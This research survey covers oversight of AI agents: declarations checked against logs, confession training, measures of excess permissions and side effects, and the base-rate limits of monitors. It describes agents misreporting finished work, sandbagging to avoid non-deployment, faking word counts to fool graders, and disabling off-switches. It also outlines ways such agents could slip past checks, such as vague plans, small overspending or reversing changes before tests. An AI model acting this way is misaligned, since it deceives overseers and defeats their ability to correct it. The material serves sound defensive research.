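*Executive Order 12968* (1995), published in the Federal Register, put the law into effect but limited when investigators could rely on the consent. They need one of the following:

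- reasonable grounds to believe that the person may be passing secrets to a foreign power
- credible information that the person has excessive debts or unexplained affluence
- circumstances showing that the person had the ability and opportunity to disclose information already known to be lost

Ames's house and car would probably have met the affluence condition by late 1989. The condition about lost information might have covered many of the 198 CIA employees who knew about the lost cases, even if they showed no sign of wealth.

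Fewer people have to file the disclosure reports. The order limits them to employees with regular access to especially sensitive matters, such as the identities of covert agents, codes or the design of nuclear weapons, and only those the agency selects must file every year. The reports cover spouses and dependent children. The order also lets agencies ask the Treasury to search its databases, which include transactions under $10,000 that banks had reported as possible money laundering. Ames had usually kept his deposits below that amount.

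These rules can't help if an agency doesn't use them. Robert Hanssen worked for the FBI for more than five years after the order, and the FBI never asked him to file a disclosure form.

### Asking an agent to declare

An overseer could ask an agent for a similar declaration. Before starting, the agent would list the systems it expected to use, the resources it needed and the changes it planned to make. For each permission it requested, it would give a reason connected with a step in that plan. At the end, it would report what it had done and anything it still held, such as a running server or a password.

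The overseer, or a program, would then compare this account with records that the agent couldn't alter. They would have to check that each claim matches a recorded event, and also look for recorded events that the account left out. The search for omissions is especially valuable because a lie detector can only test statements the agent has made.

Suppose the database agent asks for one server for an hour, and later reports that its tests passed and that it shut the server down. If the operating system has no record of a test program running, the claim about the tests is in doubt. If the bill shows the server was still running the next morning, the claim about the shutdown is false. If the identity log shows the agent created an extra credential it never mentioned, the report omits something important. Each discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as a failed shutdown command, but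 the overseer now knows what to ask about.

AScope already performs part of this comparison. At the start of a session, it draws up a list of permitted goals, resources and limits from the user's request and the agent's declared plan. Its reviewing model then checks the agent's actions against that list. This suits cases where an attacker hijacks an honest agent partway through a task. But a misaligned agent could declare a plan broad enough to cover whatever it went on to do, such as setting up "any infrastructure needed for testing". Someone other than the agent should therefore check the plan against the user's request and reject vague entries.

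Honest agents will also depart from their plans, because they often learn what a task requires only while doing it. Booth and colleagues raise this difficulty when they ask how to limit an agent's permissions if nobody can fully predict its actions. A sensible compromise would be to let the agent amend its declaration before an unplanned step but not after it. Without a rule like this, most discrepancies would probably come from ordinary improvisation.

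The comparison also can't find misconduct that fits both the declaration and the records, such as a recommendation slanted towards a favoured supplier.

### How well models describe their own conduct

Yang and colleagues found that agents' reports of finished work are often wrong. Models seem to be even less reliable when they describe their behaviour in general terms.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models abstract descriptions of situations, asked how they would behave, and compared the answers with what they did. When the models were asked directly, their answers barely correlated with their behaviour (+0.04). Asking them to choose between two situations raised the correlation to only +0.22. The models also understated their harmful behaviour, with an average bias of −0.19 that reached −0.42 on the PropensityBench test. Most of the understatement disappeared when the question was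 about a generic subject instead of the model itself.

The study concerns predictions. An agent reporting on a finished task has much better evidence, because it can usually reread its transcript. Still, the results are a reason to ask agents for declarations that logs can confirm, such as how many servers they will rent, and to give little weight to general assurances of good conduct.

### Training models to confess

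Developers could also try to make the agent's account more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a user and then received a system message with a request for a confession. In the confession, the model listed the instructions its answer should have followed, assessed whether it had followed each one, and noted any uncertainties.

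During training, a separate model scored the confession only for honesty, and that score had no effect on the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated could therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line that the model can use to turn itself in.

One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their real length, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model said it had not met the requirement.

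Across tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misconduct, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of bad answers that went unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model had misbehaved in 40% of its answers, it would have failed to confess to about one bad answer in nine.

A model might also learn to fool the grader that scores its confessions. OpenAI tested this by using the same weak grader for both answers and confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure. Barak and colleagues think this happened because confessing was easier than inventing a second lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so training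 favours the trick. If the model's proof that it cheated would convince the grader more than 50% of the time, an honest confession is the better strategy, and showing how it rigged a test is usually easy.

That argument works best for admissions. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the objection that a false assurance that nothing is wrong can be as hard to check as the original work. I think this is a serious problem for any model good enough to predict which lies will succeed. Logs could reduce the problem, since a grader with access to identity and billing records would sometimes catch a false assurance. A model trained this way might also learn which records the grader could see, so developers would need to reserve some records for testing.

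A follow-up by Barak and colleagues, using a somewhat improved version of the training, found that it generally made models more likely to admit misconduct. The exception was a test for sandbagging, in which the model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. The model often admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had done so to stay below the limit. Records of its actions would also show the wrong answers but not the motive.

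Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might confess honestly to what its overseers ask about but not reveal problems they didn't think of. When confessions failed in OpenAI's tests, it was usually because the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. The agent that wrongly claimed to have repaired the database would probably have had nothing to confess, but the server's error log would have shown the failure.

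## Measuring excess: resources, permissions and side effects beyond the task

A billing record may show that an agent rented a server for nine hours, but whether that is too long depends on the job. To measure excess, an overseer needs a baseline for the resources, access or change that the task would normally involve, and choosing that baseline is most of the difficulty.

### Two simple quantities

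Suppose a company asks an agent to update a sales report. Earlier runs of the job took about 2 machine-hours, and the job requires only permission to read the sales database. This time the agent uses 9 machine-hours and four permissions: it reads the sales database, writes to it, reads customers' emails and creates user accounts. It also leaves a program running after it delivers the report.

Resource ratio = resources used / resources that comparable runs use = 9 / 2 = 4.5

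Permission excess = permissions held or sought − permissions the task requires = 4 − 1 = 3

An overseer should compare the permissions an agent has with those the task needs item by item, not just by total. The right to create accounts is much more worrying than the right to read a second table, and the totals can match even when the agent has swapped a permission it needs for one it doesn't. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) use a similar ratio in *OverAct*, dividing the number of tools an agent calls by the smallest number that would satisfy the request. They point out that an agent can score a perfect 1 by skipping a tool it needed and calling one it didn't.

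It also matters whether the agent sought a permission or already had it. If an engineer gave the agent all four permissions in advance, the excess is the engineer's mistake, at least until the agent uses them. But agents tend to use the permissions they have. Models almost stopped making unnecessary tool calls when Zhang and colleagues gave them a list of permitted tools that matched the task exactly. Unnecessary calls rose roughly in proportion to the number of extra tools on the list.

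Neither formula measures the leftover process well. The process may need no extra permission, and its measured resource use depends on when someone checks. If it keeps one machine running, the job will have used 33 machine-hours by the same time the next day, and the resource ratio will be 16.5. An overseer who stops measuring when the agent reports that it has finished will miss this increase.

### Finding comparable runs

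A ratio of 4.5 could be ordinary variation, because agents' use of resources varies a lot even when they repeat the same job. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times per problem, and counted the tokens they used. The longest run of a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases runs differed by a factor of 30. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a typical factor of about 2.5 across ten repeats.

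Token use largely determines what a company pays for the model, but machine-hours may not follow the same pattern. *AgentCgroup* (2026) collected data on machine use by running each coding task in its own container, an isolated environment on a shared machine, and sampling the container's processor and memory use every second.

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran one model 2,700 times on five coding tasks. When the task, its wording and the model's thinking effort were held fixed, the typical spread in cost was a factor of 1.34. This is a geometric standard deviation. If costs followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of runs would fall between the typical cost divided by 1.34 and the typical cost multiplied by 1.34, and a ratio of 4.5 would be more than five standard deviations from normal. The factor of 30 that Bai and colleagues observed suggests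 that extreme runs are more common than a bell curve implies, so an overseer shouldn't take the five-standard-deviation figure literally. Because of the ordinary spread, a dishonest agent could also spend 20% more than usual, using the extra for its own purposes, and look normal in any single run.

Runs are comparable only if the instructions and settings are similar too. When Smékal shortened a full specification to a brief description of what the user wanted, costs rose by 29.7% on average and by 115% on one task. Raising the thinking effort from its lowest to its highest setting increased the average cost of a run nearly fivefold, from $0.117 to $0.561. A changed setting could therefore produce an excess as large as the one in the sales example.

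When an overseer has no earlier runs to compare against, expert estimates of a job's difficulty are a poor guide to how many tokens it will use. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of the problems experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour. The agent's own estimates are also unreliable, since models' predictions of their token use correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best and were systematically too low. Running the job once is much more informative. In Smékal's experiments, a single trial run costing 11 cents predicted the cost of other wordings and settings of that task with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without the trial.

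Even a good set of comparable runs shows only what is usual. If a model copies the whole customer database every time it updates the report, each run will have a ratio of about 1, and the copying won't register as excess. A list of required permissions avoids this problem because it is based on the task rather than the agent's past behavior, but someone has to write the list.

### Two formal measures of side effects

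Before companies gave language models access to their computers, researchers had studied side effects in small simulated worlds. They wanted to stop an agent from, say, breaking a vase because its instructions mentioned only the box it had to carry. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

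total reward = *r* − β × *d*(*s*; *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world after the agent's action, and *s*′ is the baseline state. The deviation *d* measures how far *s* is from *s*′, and β is the weight on that deviation. With a suitable β, an agent will walk around a vase, because the detour reduces its reward only slightly, but will still break eggs when asked to make an omelette.

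Krakovna and colleagues' own deviation measure is relative reachability, which is the average loss in how easily an agent can reach each possible state:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1 / |S|) × Σ max(R(*s*′; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum Σ runs over every state *x* in S. R(*s*; *x*) is the reachability of *x* from *s*. In a predictable world, it equals γ^N, where N is the smallest number of steps from *s* to *x* and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. R(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent is already in *x* and 0 if there is no route. The "max" replaces negative numbers with 0, so the measure ignores states that have become easier to reach.

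Attainable utility preservation comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, a separate paper from Turner's work on power-seeking. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Krakovna and colleagues write it as an average:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1 / |G|) × Σ |V_g(*s*′) − V_g(*s*)|

G is a set of |G| other goals, and the sum runs over every goal *g* in G. V_g(*s*) is the most reward an agent could collect from *s* onwards if it pursued *g*, with each later step's reward multiplied by another factor of γ. The vertical bars around the difference make gains and losses both count as positive. Turner and colleagues' original version compares an action with doing nothing and adds up the changes. It then divides by the total value available to an idle agent, so the result doesn't depend on the units of reward.

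As a small example, suppose a disk holds one file, the only copy of some passwords. The file can be in place, in the bin or erased. In one step, an agent can move the file between its place and the bin, or erase it from either, but it can't recover the file once erased. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose there are two other goals. One gives a reward of 1 for each step in which the file is in place, and the other gives 1 for each step in which the file is erased and its disk space is free. For either goal, an agent that starts in the rewarded state and stays there gets a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

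| State of the file | R to "in place" | R to "in the bin" | R to "erased" | V for keeping the file | V for freeing space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In place (baseline) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| In the bin | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Erased | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Relative reachability:

- Moving the file to the bin: (0.1 + 0 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.03
- Erasing it: (1 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.63

Attainable utility:

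- Moving the file to the bin: (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5
- Erasing it: (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5

The two measures use different scales, but both score erasing the file as far worse than moving it to the bin. Unlike relative reachability, attainable utility also counts the free disk space as a change, because it improves the agent's position. This adds the 1 in the last line.

This difference affects whether a measure detects acquisitions. An agent that obtains an administrator account can still reach every state it could reach before, so its relative reachability penalty may be zero. Its attainable utility penalty should be large, because the account would help with many goals. Relative reachability also gives a low score to the leftover process in the sales example, since anyone can stop it in one step. Krakovna and colleagues note that their measure could also count gains, but penalising gains can discourage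 an agent from making useful changes.

Someone also has to choose the other goals. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one of their tests, as few as five were enough to make an agent avoid side effects. They took this as evidence that actions that damage one goal tend to damage many.

### Choosing the baseline state

Relative reachability and attainable utility both depend on the baseline state *s*′. If the baseline is the starting state, changes made by other people also count as side effects. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. With this baseline, both measures led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because a world in which someone had eaten the sushi differed from the starting state. An overseer who compares snapshots of a shared disk before and after a run makes a similar error,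 since colleagues' edits will count against the agent.

The overseer could instead compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. Under this inaction baseline, the customer eats the sushi either way, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the agent may undo its own work. In another simulation, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, every step with an intact vase counted as a deviation. With most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. An agent that repaired a server under the same kind of penalty might report success and then reverse the repair.

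Stepwise inaction compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Saving the vase then counts as a deviation only once, when the agent earns its reward, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. A simple stepwise comparison misses delayed harm. Right after an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes a vase on the belt. The comparison would also miss a scheduled script that deletes files an hour later. Both groups of researchers deal with this by simulating what would happen next, with and without the action, if the agent then stayed idle.

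Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline for measuring side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car that is on a winding road and will crash if the driver does nothing. Measured against that crash, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as damage.

In Krakovna and colleagues' main experiments, both measures worked well with the stepwise baseline. Turner and colleagues tested variants of their method in five small grid worlds. The agent using the full version passed every test, the one with a starting-state baseline interfered with its surroundings, and the one with an inaction baseline undid its own work. An agent penalised only for losses of ability disabled its off-switch, because staying switched on didn't reduce its ability to do anything.

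### Why these measures are hard to use on real computers

The file example has three states, but a disk with 100 files, each either present or erased, has 2^100, or about 10^30. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that computing it exactly isn't practical for anything more complex than a grid world.

Attainable utility needs only one value function for each of the other goals, and Turner and colleagues expected it to scale better. But their agents learned these values over 6,000 practice episodes per trial, and no company would let an agent experiment on its live databases thousands of times. Most of the experiments also relied on a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. Nobody has a simulator that can predict how a customer will react to an email, or what an engineer would have done if the agent hadn't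 changed a file first.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) returns to attainable utility in a form that might suit real agents. It allows arbitrary scoring functions in place of learned values, and adjusts the penalty's weight during use to control the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This removes the need to calculate what an agent could achieve in every state, but the result depends on how good the scoring functions are.

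### Checking each call against a written policy

The more common approach in 2026 is to compare an agent's actions with written rules. Checking whether an action broke a rule is easier than measuring how far the world has moved from a baseline.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn a company's written policy into rules that ordinary software can check before each tool call. The software relies on facts from tool results and the user's messages, never on the agent's own claims. In simulated customer service work for an airline, 66.3% of an unrestricted agent's calls that changed something, such as a booking, broke the policy. The rules reduced this to 2.6%, and in a similar test for a shop they reduced it from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent also made fewer such calls with the rules in place, 116 instead of 353, but task success stayed the same or improved.

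The original violation rate was 66.3%, but it falls to 36.8% under a more permissive reading of the policy's requirement to get the customer's confirmation.

Turning a policy into rules is also error-prone. The language model turned an instruction to authenticate the user before taking any action into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the tools needed to authenticate. Yu and colleagues' automatic checks and voting process kept only 10 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 5 of 53 for the shop.

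Rules like these catch excess only if the people who wrote the policy anticipated it. In a banking test, attackers planted instructions telling the agent to send them money. The rules blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 cases the agent sent the money to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed. The rules also blocked a legitimate payment because the recipient's account number appeared only in a bill.

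Yu and colleagues compared their fixed rules with Progent, a system that can have a language model write a new policy for each task. Progent comes closer to listing the permissions a task requires, but requests are often too vague for that. If a customer asks the agent to pay a bill "like last month", the request doesn't name the recipient, so a policy based on it can't rule out paying the attacker. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.5% to 5.6%, and the fixed rules reduced it to zero. On banking tasks without an attack, the agent completed 79.2% with no protection, 62.5% with Progent and 70.8% with the fixed rules. There were only 16 such tasks, so the difference between the two systems could be due to chance.

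### Asking a model whether an action was needed

An AI judge can consider cases that no rule covers. It might judge that updating a sales report doesn't require creating accounts, even if the policy never mentions accounts. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* used two language models as judges to build its test of needlessly powerful tools. Before human review, it dropped any tool that either model judged unable to complete the task.

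Using a judge on live work is slower than using rules. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a system in which a language model reads the whole conversation before each call that changes something, and their simulations took 74% longer on average. Their own rules took microseconds per decision. Judges can also be inconsistent. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn in *VeriHarm-Bench* that changing the judge model or its instructions may change the verdict on the same conduct.

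An agent could also judge its own tool calls. Zhang and colleagues had models justify each planned call using the user's words, then remove the calls they couldn't justify. On less specific requests, this lowered the ratio of tools called to tools needed from 2.28 to 1.68, but the share of needed tools that the models called also fell, from 94% to 89%.

Most of the improvement came from the instruction to remove calls. When the models only had to justify their calls, the ratio rose to 2.42, apparently because having a reason made them more willing to act. An overseer who asks an agent to explain its access requests but never refuses any might therefore make the problem worse. A misaligned agent that wanted the access could also decide that every call was justified, so this method is better suited to careless agents.

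### Benchmarks of excess access

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare. A request to check a bank balance, for example, needs one tool, but an agent might also look up the customer's transactions and card details. All seven models called more tools than necessary, and their average ratios of tools called to tools needed ranged from 1.18 to 2.39. They rarely called extra tools when the request was precise, but for vague requests the average ratio was about 2.7.

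In the study, a tool counted as necessary only if the user's literal words called for it, which is a strict standard. When people reviewed 340 of the excess calls, they judged 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% welcome. For precise requests, they judged 93.3% unwanted. I think permission excess is therefore a more useful signal when the request is precise, because with a vague request even the user may not know what the task requires.

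In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, six of the eleven models chose a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Many of these choices followed errors. The researchers made the weaker tools fail temporarily for reasons such as a lost connection, which more privilege wouldn't fix. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An overseer should therefore check for recent errors before drawing strong conclusions from a sudden request for more access.

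Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably reduce its use of needlessly powerful tools. In one experiment, such training cut a model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of these tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at the choice of tools worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

### Benchmarks of side effects

Qu and colleagues decided in advance which actions would be out of bounds, so they didn't have to calculate deviation from a baseline. For each of 500 scenarios, they wrote checks for particular violations, such as deleting a password file. They recorded files before and after each run, and logged both shell commands and the agent's built-in editing tools, because shell logs alone would miss some edits. A person reviewed 50 of the results and found no violations that the checks had missed, but 24% of the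 runs the checks flagged contained no violation. All of these false alarms came from one type of scenario.

The rate of overstepping depended heavily on the software around the model. With Sonnet 4.6 in both products, Claude Code overstepped in 27.7% of runs and OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 1.1%. An overseer who switches products may therefore need a new baseline even if the model stays the same.

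Results from the main benchmark also weaken Qu and colleagues' finding about the effect of stating what is allowed. The 17.1-point difference came from a smaller, hand-picked set of scenarios. When the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios, the difference was only 2.6 points for the same product and model.

Rates also depend on how researchers choose their scenarios. *SNARE* (2026), which adapts scenarios to bring out overstepping, reports it in 19.51% of its benign tasks across 10,000 runs, compared with an average of 10.8% in Qu and colleagues' benchmark.

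Chen and colleagues selected for harm even more directly. They started with coding tasks that already had tests for a correct result. Language models then made small changes to each task's wording and wrote a second test to detect a particular kind of damage. The researchers kept a task only if an agent passed the first test while causing the damage. In one example, the user wants a script that adds one file's contents to another and can run repeatedly without adding them twice. The agent achieves this by emptying the first file, which the user didn't ask it to change.

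Chen and colleagues then gave the 150 highest-scoring tasks to four stronger agents. The agents completed 95.1% of the tasks correctly but only 37.0% without the damage. Weaker agents had already caused damage on these tasks, so the result can't be used to estimate how often agents cause damage in ordinary work. It does show that passing a task's tests is poor evidence that an agent did nothing else. The definition of damage is also somewhat subjective. Human reviewers accepted 84% of a sample of the chosen tasks as valid, and they agreed with one another only moderately.

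These damage tests check only the final state of the system, so they miss anything an agent does and later reverses. An agent could give itself access to a folder, copy the contents elsewhere and restore the original settings before the test runs. The identity log would still contain both permission changes, so an overseer has reason to measure excess at each step as well as at the end.

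## From an anomaly to a justified suspicion

If misaligned runs are rare, most of the runs an overseer flags will be false alarms, even when the records are complete and the baseline is sound. This is true whether the overseer checks what agents say or what they do. The best-known worked example concerns the polygraph.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

In 2003 the US National Research Council reviewed the research on polygraphs and called the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak". It measured accuracy from 57 studies, all of which tested people about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. In such tests, an examiner can ask a definite question, such as whether a person took a file home yesterday. The Council concluded that these tests detect lies "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least in people not trained to beat them.

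Screening employees is harder because a question like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" is so broad that an honest employee may not know the right answer. The committee thought accuracy was almost certainly lower in screening than in tests about specific incidents, and that the 57 studies probably overstated accuracy even for those tests.

The committee's accuracy index is the same measure as the AUROC used for AI lie detectors. Across 52 sets of laboratory results, the median was 0.86. For its example the committee generously assumed 0.90 and imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. The examiner can set the test to catch most spies or to limit false alarms:

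| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Share of those failing who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

The second setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but it misses eight of the ten spies. Passing the test at this setting is almost no evidence of loyalty, because one in 1,000 employees overall is a spy, compared with one in 1,245 of those who pass.

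The committee advised agencies that use the polygraph for screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors sometimes screen with weak tests too, but they usually have a more accurate test for patients who test positive. There is no such follow-up test for the polygraph. The committee saw good theoretical reasons to combine the polygraph with other kinds of screening, but found no serious research on doing so.

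Testing fewer people can also raise the share of spies among those who fail. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department cut its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500. Suppose the ten spies in the example all belonged to a group of 2,500 with the most sensitive access. The first setting would then flag about 400 loyal employees instead of 1,598, and about one in 50 of those who failed would be a spy, instead of one in 200. The list of people with access to the lost cases narrowed the search for Aldrich Ames in the same way.

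### The same sum for a million runs

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs, of which 100 are misaligned. A check flags 90% of the misaligned runs and 1% of the innocent ones. It produces 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only one flagged run in 112 is misaligned. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are true = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

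When *b* is tiny, improving *d* hardly helps. A check that caught all 100 misaligned runs would still raise 9,999 false alarms, and the share of its alarms that were true would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Reducing *f* helps much more. A check that caught only half the misaligned runs but flagged just 0.01% of the others would raise 50 true alarms and 100 false ones.

The formula is the same for every kind of evidence. If Apollo's probe for deception kept its 1% false-alarm rate here, it too would produce 9,999 false alarms. Yang and colleagues' checker for coding agents' reports had a detection rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of about 2%. On a million reports with 100 bad ones, about one in 230 of its alarms would be right. At the 37% base rate they found in real reports, about 96% would be right, treating each report as a single claim. A company that finds the checker excellent for catching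 sloppy reports could therefore still find it useless for catching rare, deliberate deception.

Nobody knows the base rate for misaligned agents, and 100 in a million is only an illustration. The rate could be far higher for some models in some settings, such as the simulated hacking exercises in which Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders in 60% of runs. If a check with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flagged one of those runs, it would be right about 99% of the time.

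The choice between checking statements and checking footprints therefore depends largely on their error rates. Checking footprints has an advantage when the overseer can write a narrow rule. Honest agents should rarely use a password that nobody issued to them, so a rule that flags this could have a very low false-alarm rate. A broad measure, such as whether a run spends more than comparable runs, lacks this advantage because honest runs vary so much. Checks on statements can raise false alarms whenever agents make honest mistakes in their reports.

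The alarms also take time to review. If each one takes a person half an hour, all 10,089 will take about 5,000 hours, or 56 hours for every misaligned run found.

### When a second signal helps

Now suppose the company applies a second check, with the same error rates, to the runs the first one flagged. If the two checks' errors are independent, the second will flag 81 of the 90 misaligned runs and about 100 of the 9,999 innocent ones. Nearly half the runs with two flags will be misaligned, and reviewing them all will take about 90 hours. The second check can also be fairly expensive, since it examines only about 1% of all runs.

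The company could instead investigate every run that either check flagged. It would catch 99 of the 100 misaligned runs, but would also have to investigate 19,898 false alarms.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. Independence would mean that an innocent run flagged by the first check is no more likely than any other innocent run to be flagged by the second. Suppose a lost connection makes an agent's usual tool fail. The agent retries several times, which uses more resources, and then switches to a more powerful tool. A check on resources and a check on permissions may both flag the run for the same innocent reason. The agent may also misreport what happened out of confusion, which could trigger a check on its statements.

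Faulty records can cause the same problem. If two agents share an API key and the overseer attributes one agent's server to the other, the second agent will seem to have overspent. Its honest report, which doesn't mention the server, will also look like a lie.

The table below shows how quickly the benefit disappears as more of the false alarms overlap. It keeps the number of misaligned runs with two flags at 81. That number can only vary between 80 and 90, because each check catches 90 of the 100 misaligned runs.

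| Share of the first check's false alarms that the second repeats | Innocent runs with two flags | Share of runs with two flags that are misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 45% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 7% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 4% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.8% |

An overseer can estimate the overlap by applying both checks to runs that are almost certainly innocent. Among 100,000 such runs, two independent checks with 1% false-alarm rates should flag about 10 runs in common. If they flag 200 in common, the overlap is 20%.

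It also helps to choose signals that have different innocent explanations, as Ames's bank deposits and his lunches with a Soviet official did.

### Tests on human employees

Computer security researchers ran into the base-rate problem long before AI agents existed. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a network with a couple of dozen users, which might write 1,000,000 log records a day. It groups these into 100,000 events and assumes that two are intrusions. Even a detector that caught both would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

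Axelsson also looked at research on power station and paper mill operators, which suggested that most of them stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Dismissed alarms also contributed to an incident at OpenAI.

Axelsson compared published detectors with his requirement. Those that learned normal behaviour and flagged departures from it had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirement, but their detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks. Anyone monitoring agents faces the same trade-off, because a rule narrow enough to keep false alarms down will also miss misconduct that its author didn't think of.

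To do better, researchers needed records of employees at work, which companies rarely share. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer (2013) describe producing artificial records for a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Their software simulates a company whose employees have friends, interests and varying job satisfaction. In one scenario, an employee whose colleagues have been laid off becomes less punctual and then uploads company documents to Dropbox.

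These records, known as the CERT data, became the standard test. One version covers 1,000 employees over 502 days and contains 32.8 million events, according to *Unsupervised User-Based Insider Threat Detection Using Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Models* (2022). Seventy of the employees are malicious, and their misconduct makes up 0.03% of the data.

*Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues, 2017) used a larger version with 4,000 employees. Its neural networks learned how often each person did 408 kinds of action, such as copying files from removable drives in the afternoon. They then ranked every user-day (one person's activity on one day) by how unusual it was. To find 90% of the malicious user-days, analysts would have to review 250 user-days every day. This would reduce the amount they review by 93.5%,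 but over the roughly 70 working days of the test they would still review about 17,500 user-days to find 18 malicious ones.

Real companies would probably be harder still. Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real records to copy, so they chose most settings ad hoc, and the real data the programme later used were much messier. They warn that artificial data can show whether a program finds the heaviest users of USB drives, but not whether those people are more likely to be malicious. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) still calls the CERT data the canonical benchmark, although they contain no Slack threads or other records typical of a modern office.

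The same DARPA programme also tested detectors on records of real people. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) uses records of about 5,500 employees. Monitoring software on their computers logged some 5.5 million actions a day. A separate team planted misconduct, based on real cases, in the records of suitable employees. The detectors' designers submitted their results before learning what that team had planted.

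One of their best detectors invented fake user-days by choosing each feature separately, which destroyed the usual connections between features. It then learned to tell real user-days from fake ones, and treated real ones that looked fake as anomalies. Another detector looked for a specific pattern, in which an ambitious employee recruits colleagues to steal company secrets. The table shows how many of the planted user-days each detector placed near the top of its list:

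| Detector and month | AUROC | Planted user-days | Found in the top 50 | Found in the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General detector, September | 0.970 | 98 | 2 | 72 |
| General detector, October | 0.979 | 44 | 2 | 37 |
| Ambitious-leader detector, September | 0.806 | 98 | 9 | 48 |

In September, only 1.4% of the 5,000 user-days ranked highest by the detector with an AUROC of 0.970 involved misconduct. The ambitious-leader detector had a much lower AUROC but did better in the top 50, the part of the list a busy analyst would read. Overseers comparing monitors for agents should therefore look at the false-alarm rate at the threshold they will use, because an AUROC also averages over thresholds that would flag more cases than anyone could review.

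These tests also give some support to combining signals. When Senator and colleagues removed the 29 features that looked weakest on their own, the general detector's AUROC fell from 0.970 to 0.793. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) continued the project with 16 months of data and merged the scores of many detectors. The method favoured detectors whose scores agreed least with those already included, as long as the combined result still matched the overall consensus.

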